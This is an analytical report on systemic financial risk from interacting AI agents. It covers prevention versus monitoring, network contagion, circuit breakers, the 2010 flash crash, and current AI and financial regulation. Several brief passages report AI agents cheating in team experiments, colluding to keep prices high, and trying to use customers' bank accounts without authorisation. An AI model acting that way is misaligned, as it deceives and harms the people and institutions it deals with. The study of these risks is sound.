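In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that only prevention built in beforehand reduces harm that is both irreversible and shared by many agents through a common model. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, and they call the paper preliminary.

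Banks hold capital to absorb losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that holding reserves doesn't work for some harms from AI agents, since no reserve can make leaked records secret again. Adding more agents doesn't average out the risk either if they share a model and so fail together.

Their first proof measures risk by the average loss in the worst 1% of an agent's tasks. Suppose 0.59% of tasks lead to an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. These could make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500. The company in their example will accept an average of only $2,500. Their model assumes that review and reversal have no effect on these losses, so neither can bring the average below the limit. To meet the limit in this example, the company must make about 99% of the harmful acts impossible.

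The result depends heavily on the assumption that review can't stop the act. Nagaraj and Lee concede that if review blocks a share *q* of such acts, the minimum loss falls to 1 − *q* times its previous value. In their simulation, irreversible losses alone bring the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes to $147,979. Review would have to block 98.3% of the acts to reduce that figure to the $2,500 limit. This is a demanding standard for reviewers, but not much more demanding than preventing 99% of the acts by design, and both approaches depend on taking effect before the act does.

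Their second proof concerns monitoring while agents are running. If irreversible acts occur at an average rate of Λ a year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − e^(−Λ*T*).

At a rate of 2% a year, the chance of the act occurring within ten years is about 18%, however many monitors the company adds. Halving the rate cuts the chance to about 9.5%. This proof assumes that the act takes no time and that monitors cannot change its rate.

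Many real acts do take time. A payment might not be final until the next day, which gives a monitor a chance to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, but they count a compulsory delay as prevention because designers build it in beforehand. A delay helps only if someone or something checks the payment while it is pending, so this kind of prevention still needs monitoring. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on how they classify measures.

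Still, the argument gives designers a useful approach, which is to identify the acts that nobody could reverse, then remove the permission to perform them or make them slow enough to check. In the monograph's final chapter, an ability removed this way stays removed however capable agents become, while detection has to keep improving. But in the model, growing capability can also create new dangerous acts, so designers would have to keep reviewing which permissions to remove. All the numbers in the monograph are illustrative, so a regulator can't use the proofs to estimate how large the danger is.

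Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single underlying model, but warn that variety isn't enough if agents copy one another more under stress. Suppose each agent adds a fraction *λ* of the group's average harm to its own. The average is then 1/(1 − *λ*) times what it would be without copying. If *λ* rises from 0.5 in calm times to 0.8 in a crisis, average harm rises from two to five times its level without copying. This happens even if every agent runs on a different model and their initial errors are independent.

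### Harm that moves to another place

A rule can also reduce harm where regulators are looking but increase it elsewhere. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that companies adapt to regulation by moving activities to less regulated places, passing risks to their customers or changing only what regulators measure.

Paz gives no data on how often this happens, and partial displacement doesn't by itself cancel a gain. If a marketplace's rules stop 100 harmful trades and 30 reappear elsewhere, there are still 70 fewer. The rules do more harm than good only if those 30 trades cause more damage than the original 100 would have. A fair test of a rule therefore has to count harm outside the regulated market as well as inside it.

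Some displacement happens without evasion. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, prove that connections which protect banks from small losses can bring them all down after a large one. In their model, banks owe one another money and must pay depositors and other outside creditors first. A loss is large if it exceeds the total amount that all the banks have left after paying those outsiders.

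Suppose ten banks each have one unit left, so the critical loss is ten. The banks owe one another large sums, and a loss hits one of them. The table shows how many banks fail under three arrangements.

| Size of the loss | Every bank lends to every other | Each bank lends to one other, in a ring | Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
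| 12 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

When the loss is six, the first bank uses its own unit and can't repay the other five. If all ten banks lend to one another, the shortfall costs each of its nine creditors about 0.56, which they can afford. In a group of five, the four creditors would each lose 1.25, so they fail too. When the loss is twelve, ten linked banks don't have enough between them to cover it, and all fail. If they are split into two separate groups of five, the group that wasn't involved survives.

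The ring has the fewest links of any connected arrangement in the model, but it does badly in every row, because each failing bank passes its whole shortfall to one creditor. Cutting links is therefore not enough to make a system safe. A system withstands large losses better when it is divided into groups with little or no exposure to one another.

Separation can also increase outside creditors' losses. After a loss of twelve units, they lose two when all ten banks fail, but seven when the banks are in separate groups. Separation protects the other banks partly by leaving more of the loss with depositors at the bank that was hit.

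The best arrangement depends on the losses one expects. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of this research, makes the same point. If every loss were either six or twelve, linking all the banks would cause fewer failures on average as long as more than five-ninths of the losses were six. Rare large losses are the hardest to estimate, so a regulator may not know whether the share of smaller losses is above that threshold.

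The lesson applies only partly to AI agents. When more banks share a financial loss, each bank loses less, but if ten agents read a wrong part number, each gets the whole error. More readers therefore make contagion worse unless some of them correct the error. But connections between agents can also carry warnings and spare stock. A firewall that keeps errors out might stop one bicycle maker from learning about a faulty batch of cables, or from buying replacements from another maker.

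### Safety devices that cause accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described another way for risk to move. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and depend on one another so closely that nobody has time to intervene. Safety devices add more parts and interactions, so they can cause accidents themselves. In 1966, a metal plate added for safety at the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

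Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year. A device that prevents half of these accidents but has a 0.1% chance each year of causing one would cut the total risk to 0.6%. But in a plant where the original risk was only 0.1%, the same device would raise it to 0.15%. A safeguard against a very rare disaster must therefore be extremely reliable, or at least fail in ways that do much less damage than the disaster would.

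Shared safeguards need particular care because they can make many firms fail at once. If ten bicycle makers use the same automatic pause and one odd price notice triggers it everywhere, the pause prevents ten wild orders but leaves the steel mill with no orders that day. Firms could reduce this danger by using different triggers, or by pausing only unusual orders. Some changes in architecture are consistent with Perrow's argument, since looser connections and more time to recover would make a system less prone to the accidents Perrow described.

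The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. In the 1980s they studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which ran complex and closely connected operations with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and letting the person nearest a problem act on it, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior crew member can stop a landing.

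These organisations show that complicated safeguards can work well for years, but a good record can partly reflect luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan later examined the safety of American nuclear weapons and found many near misses behind a record with no accidental nuclear war. Besides good structure, high reliability also depended on conditions that purchasing agents from competing firms lack. A carrier's crew trains together, has one commander and wants the ship to survive. The research therefore supports combining good architecture with agents disposed to look after the whole system.

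### Training agents to consider the group

The strongest alternative to governing architecture is to train models to consider everyone their actions affect. Unlike a rule, which covers only the marketplace that adopts it, a model's disposition stays with it wherever it operates, including places where nobody can set the rules. A well-trained agent might also recognise a danger that the designers of a fixed limit didn't foresee, and it wouldn't have to block every harmless act that resembled a harmful one.

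Some results already favour changing the models themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied its teammates' cheating in Vaid's experiments, and upgrading to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethical gap between teams and single agents in some of Shen and colleagues' tasks. A few developers also supply the models behind a very large number of agents, so persuading them to change their training could be easier than persuading thousands of marketplaces to change their rules.

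Großmann's doubt about whether alignment carries over also applies to such groups, because they still have to deal with the people and institutions around them. That is a good reason not to treat group training as a complete solution, but the same objection applies to architecture, since making a marketplace safe doesn't guarantee that the wider economy will be.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which group an agent should serve. Sellers' agents that serve all the sellers may keep prices high at the buyers' expense. An agent that gives weight to everyone's interests may serve its owner worse, and the owner can switch to a more loyal agent. Good intentions also cannot replace missing information, such as what other firms are about to order. And if every developer trains its agents on the same mistaken idea of the common good, they may all fail in the same way at once.

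Training is probably the better remedy when agents have the information they need and their owners share the goal, as in a software team. Architecture is better when agents lack information, when their owners profit from the harm, or when one failure would be irreversible. A trained disposition is also hard to verify, and a spending limit can reduce the damage if the training fails.

### Who could impose an architecture

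When agents have many owners, their architecture is easiest to govern if the party at risk controls a connection. The steel mill can limit its daily sales without asking the bicycle makers, and it has good reason to do so.

People outside the transaction can't protect themselves this way, and whoever controls the market may not want to protect them. In the earlier example of two firms that sell the same product, buyers spend 2,222 when the firms compete and 2,500 when they collude. A marketplace that takes a 10% commission would earn about 222 in the first case and 250 in the second. This gives it a reason to tolerate collusion, though it might still act against it to keep its customers or avoid legal trouble.

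Even well-meaning owners tend to do too little to prevent failures that spread. In a 2013 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks considered how their decisions affected their immediate creditors but not the rest of the network. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for prevention. In their model, each firm pays to reduce the danger to itself, including danger that spreads to other firms and comes back, but ignores the damage that stays with those firms. If ten firms all deal with one another and each adds 5% of its own failure risk to every other firm's, each will choose only about 57% of the prevention that would be best for the group.

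Discussion wouldn't help in this model, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that someone must either cut the connections or require a minimum level of prevention. A binding contract among the ten firms could set the same minimum. But each firm would do even better if the other nine signed and it stayed out, so voluntary agreement may be hard to reach.

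Whoever sets the minimum also needs to know whom to hold responsible. Großmann argues that the people who deploy agents, enable their actions or supply their resources should remain identifiable and accountable. This would let an authority act against an owner in its territory, but would have little effect on owners elsewhere unless banks, cloud companies or other governments cooperated.

The right minimum level of prevention may differ between firms. Nagaraj and Lee would demand more from firms that can spread harm to many others, which they measure by adding up the direct and indirect routes through the network. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that common measures of this kind can pick out the wrong banks, because a bank passes on losses only after it has used up its own spare funds. A regulator would therefore have to find out how harm passes between agents before deciding which owners need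 the strictest rules.

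## What present rules act on

Most AI laws apply to one model at a time, or to the company that develops it, and don't require anyone to find out how harm passes between agents. Financial regulators have made rules about connections between firms and between trading programs for decades, but have only begun to consider how to adapt those rules to AI agents.

### Laws about models and their developers

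Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets out the main duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. They must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

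The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act comes closest to addressing interaction. It lists colluding and conflicting with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider. But a developer can consider these tendencies by testing its own model with simulated partners, and doesn't have to test it with the other companies' agents it will interact with once deployed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly regulates developers' procedures. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon,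 committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A market crash caused by thousands of agents that each followed their instructions would fall outside this definition, regardless of the size of the losses.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

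At the federal level, the US has a voluntary agreement and several proposals. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced that six of them would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

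In December 2026, the news site Transformer compared the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

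| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | The single model and its developer's procedures |
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer's procedures |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer's procedures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | The developer's procedures |
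| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer's procedures |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Bills before Congress | The single model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The single model and its developer's procedures |

None of the laws in the table requires testing several companies' deployed systems together, and the bills' main measures don't include such a test. A developer could object that a duty to run one would be unfair, because it can't make its rivals take part. That is a reason to give the job to a public body such as a regulator, which could require them to.

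Incident reports could still help reveal systemic risk. If four developers each reported an incident on the same morning, an authority that compared the reports might find a common cause that none of the four could see. But the authority would receive reports only of incidents serious enough to meet the legal definitions, and many failures that matter in combination are minor for each agent.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

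Some financial rules act directly on arrangement. International banking standards, for example, generally limit a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of its core capital. EU law requires trading venues to have their members test trading algorithms, and to provide an environment for these tests, so that the algorithms don't contribute to disorderly markets. Venues must also be able to halt trading.

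The best-known case for such a halt is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

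Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts, then began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew. The value of outstanding orders to buy E-Minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price dropped by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

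At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected that the next trades would move the price too far and paused trading for five seconds. According to the official report, selling pressure eased and interest in buying increased during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

The pause covered only the futures, however. Many firms that traded individual shares had their own automatic pauses, and some withdrew from the market while staff checked whether the prices were real. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny. The existing market-wide halt was not triggered because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

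The crash was systemic in the sense used here, because the programs' reactions to one another turned a large sale into a collapse. Better individual design could also have helped, since a program with a minimum price would probably have done less damage. The cause is still in dispute. The exchange objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading during the sale, and US prosecutors later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel. The timing of the recovery is clearer, but one recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, since the low price might have attracted buyers anyway.

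### The record of circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading after a large price move. After 2010, US regulators introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the thresholds for the whole stock market. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The 7% threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. This is encouraging, but the group was judging a system that its own members helped to run, and it had no similar days without halts for comparison.

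The main objection to trading halts is that traders may rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a fund needs to sell some shares today. Selling immediately costs €50,000 more than spreading the sale over the afternoon, but a halt for the rest of the day would cost the fund €500,000. It should sell immediately if it thinks the chance of such a halt is above 10%. When prices are down 3%, the chance may be only 2%. When they are down 6%, it may be 30%, and many funds therefore sell immediately, which pushes prices to the threshold for a halt.

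In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found this effect in a mathematical model of a stock market. The circuit breaker narrowed the range of prices within a day, as regulators would want, but it also made prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold once they were near it.

China had a similar experience in January 2016. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies, and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rules' first day, the index reached both thresholds. It did so again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the market opened, and regulators then suspended the rules. The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. Investors also had other reasons to sell, so some of the selling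 would have happened without the rules.

Investment funds provide clearer evidence. From 2016, US rules let certain money market funds block withdrawals if less than 30% of their assets could be turned into cash within a week. A study by Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou found that in March 2020, investors withdrew money faster from funds that were closer to this threshold. No fund actually blocked withdrawals, so the fear that one might was enough to make investors withdraw. In 2023, the SEC stopped tying funds' ability to block withdrawals to the 30% threshold.

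Halting one part of a market can also disturb the rest. On 24 August 2015, US markets halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and traders use the prices of those shares to estimate the fund's value. The halts made this harder, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger or weaker. Human traders disagree about the chance of a halt, so they don't all rush at the same time, but agents that share a model might all decide to sell at once. Developers could train agents not to rush, but any owner whose agent waited while others sold would lose money. A pause helps only if someone uses it to reconsider or new buyers arrive. If most agents read the same false report and run on similar models, they may return with the same orders when trading resumes.

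A trading halt guarantees that no agent, whatever its disposition, can trade on the closed exchange unless it can break into the exchange's software. The guarantee doesn't cover trading before or after the halt, or in other markets.

### Warnings about AI agents in finance

Financial authorities started to warn about AI agents well before agents became common in trading. On 16 November, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve gave his fourth speech in a year to focus entirely on AI, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026). He warned that traders who rely on a few similar models could react alike to news and disrupt markets. He also said that few firms yet used generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

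The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites recent incidents as further evidence that both individual agents and groups of agents are hard to control. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent works as intended. The committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited.

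A survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority suggests that AI agents in finance still have limited autonomy. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures count firms rather than the money their agents handled, so they don't reflect that one large bank could matter more than dozens of small firms.

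Agents that serve ordinary customers may cause trouble sooner than trading agents. Barr described agents that notice a better interest rate or a sign that a bank is in difficulty, then move their owners' savings automatically. Suppose a bank can immediately pay out 15% of its deposits. If customers withdraw 5% a day, it has three days to sell assets or borrow from the central bank, but if agents withdraw the full 15% in ten minutes, it has almost no time. This could happen even if each agent is serving its owner well. Major banks also told Barr that they had found agents trying to use customers' accounts without authorisation that the bank could verify.

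Some of the concern about AI in finance has little to do with how agents interact. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a risk to financial stability, citing cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a possible fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and the AI warning in its August *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) is also about cyberattacks.

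### Proposals for limits and tests

The proposal closest to a circuit breaker for AI agents comes from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech given on 30 June, she raised the possibility of limiting or stopping trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as an idea for research, not a rule or a draft rule. She also suggested building public policy goals into agents' objectives, which would change the agents themselves.

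The research includes Project Logos, in which the Bank of England, the BIS and Germany's central bank put AI agents in a simulated financial market to find out which design features lead to herding. Such experiments come closer to testing interacting systems than anything the AI laws require, but no firm has to pass them before it deploys an agent. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance.

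Other proposals would limit what agents can do or separate them from the rest of the market. A Hong Kong Economic Journal report, *智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), lists the safeguards that Barr called for, including technical limits on what an agent can do and checks that a customer consented to the specific action. These could stop an unauthorised transfer, but would do little about a run in which every customer had consented. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues for segmented markets that keep a human fallback, because people may be unable to predict how AI agents will act. As with the separate groups of banks in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, segmentation could protect one part of the market from a failure in another, though it might also leave each part with fewer buyers.

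Breeden also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. She warned that repairs can cause disruption too, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. If every bank rushes to install the same security fix, a fault in it could disrupt them all at once.

In December 2025 Cecchetti and colleagues recommended stronger circuit breakers, recalibrated capital and liquidity requirements, and labels showing where financial products use AI. They also wanted AI providers and users to bear some of the risk they create. In their view, existing rules, including the AI Act, mainly protect individuals and shelter firms from legal liability, and may therefore not do enough about systemic risk. Their committee is advisory, so its recommendations are not binding.

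The FSB's proposals aren't binding either. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published on 10 June, states that the board's decisions create no legal rights or obligations. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the 12 proposed practices cover firms' governance, their management of AI systems, cyber risk and outside suppliers. These practices mostly concern what each firm does, so they could make individual failures less common, but a firm that followed all 12 could still use the same model as its competitors.

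Existing law applies to AI agents as it does to other software. An AI agent that trades on an exchange must stop when the exchange halts trading, and a bank that uses agents must still meet its capital requirements. But Breeden said the Bank of England's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and doubted that people could realistically check every action an agent takes.

### Suppliers that many firms share

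The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is the clearest binding rule on a shared dependence. It lets European financial authorities designate a technology supplier as critical based on how many important firms rely on it, how hard it would be to replace and how much its failure would disrupt finance. These criteria concern the supplier's position in the system, whereas the AI Act classifies a model mainly by its capabilities.

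In November 2025, the authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, which named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Overseers can inspect a critical supplier, demand information and recommend changes. A supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why, but as a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using its service. Before signing a contract, financial firms must consider whether it would leave them too dependent on one supplier. The law sets no numerical limit on this dependence, whereas banks face a 25% limit on their exposure to one counterparty.

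The UK has a similar scheme for what it calls critical third parties. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the scheme by the end of the year. Switching suppliers may not be easy. A workshop described in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) found few alternatives to the main providers of models and computing power.

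Both schemes are designed mainly for breakdowns, such as a cloud service that stops working or a cyberattack that spreads through a supplier. A shared AI model can do harm while the service is running normally. If it gives 50 banks the same bad advice about a loan, each bank has to notice the mistake for itself.
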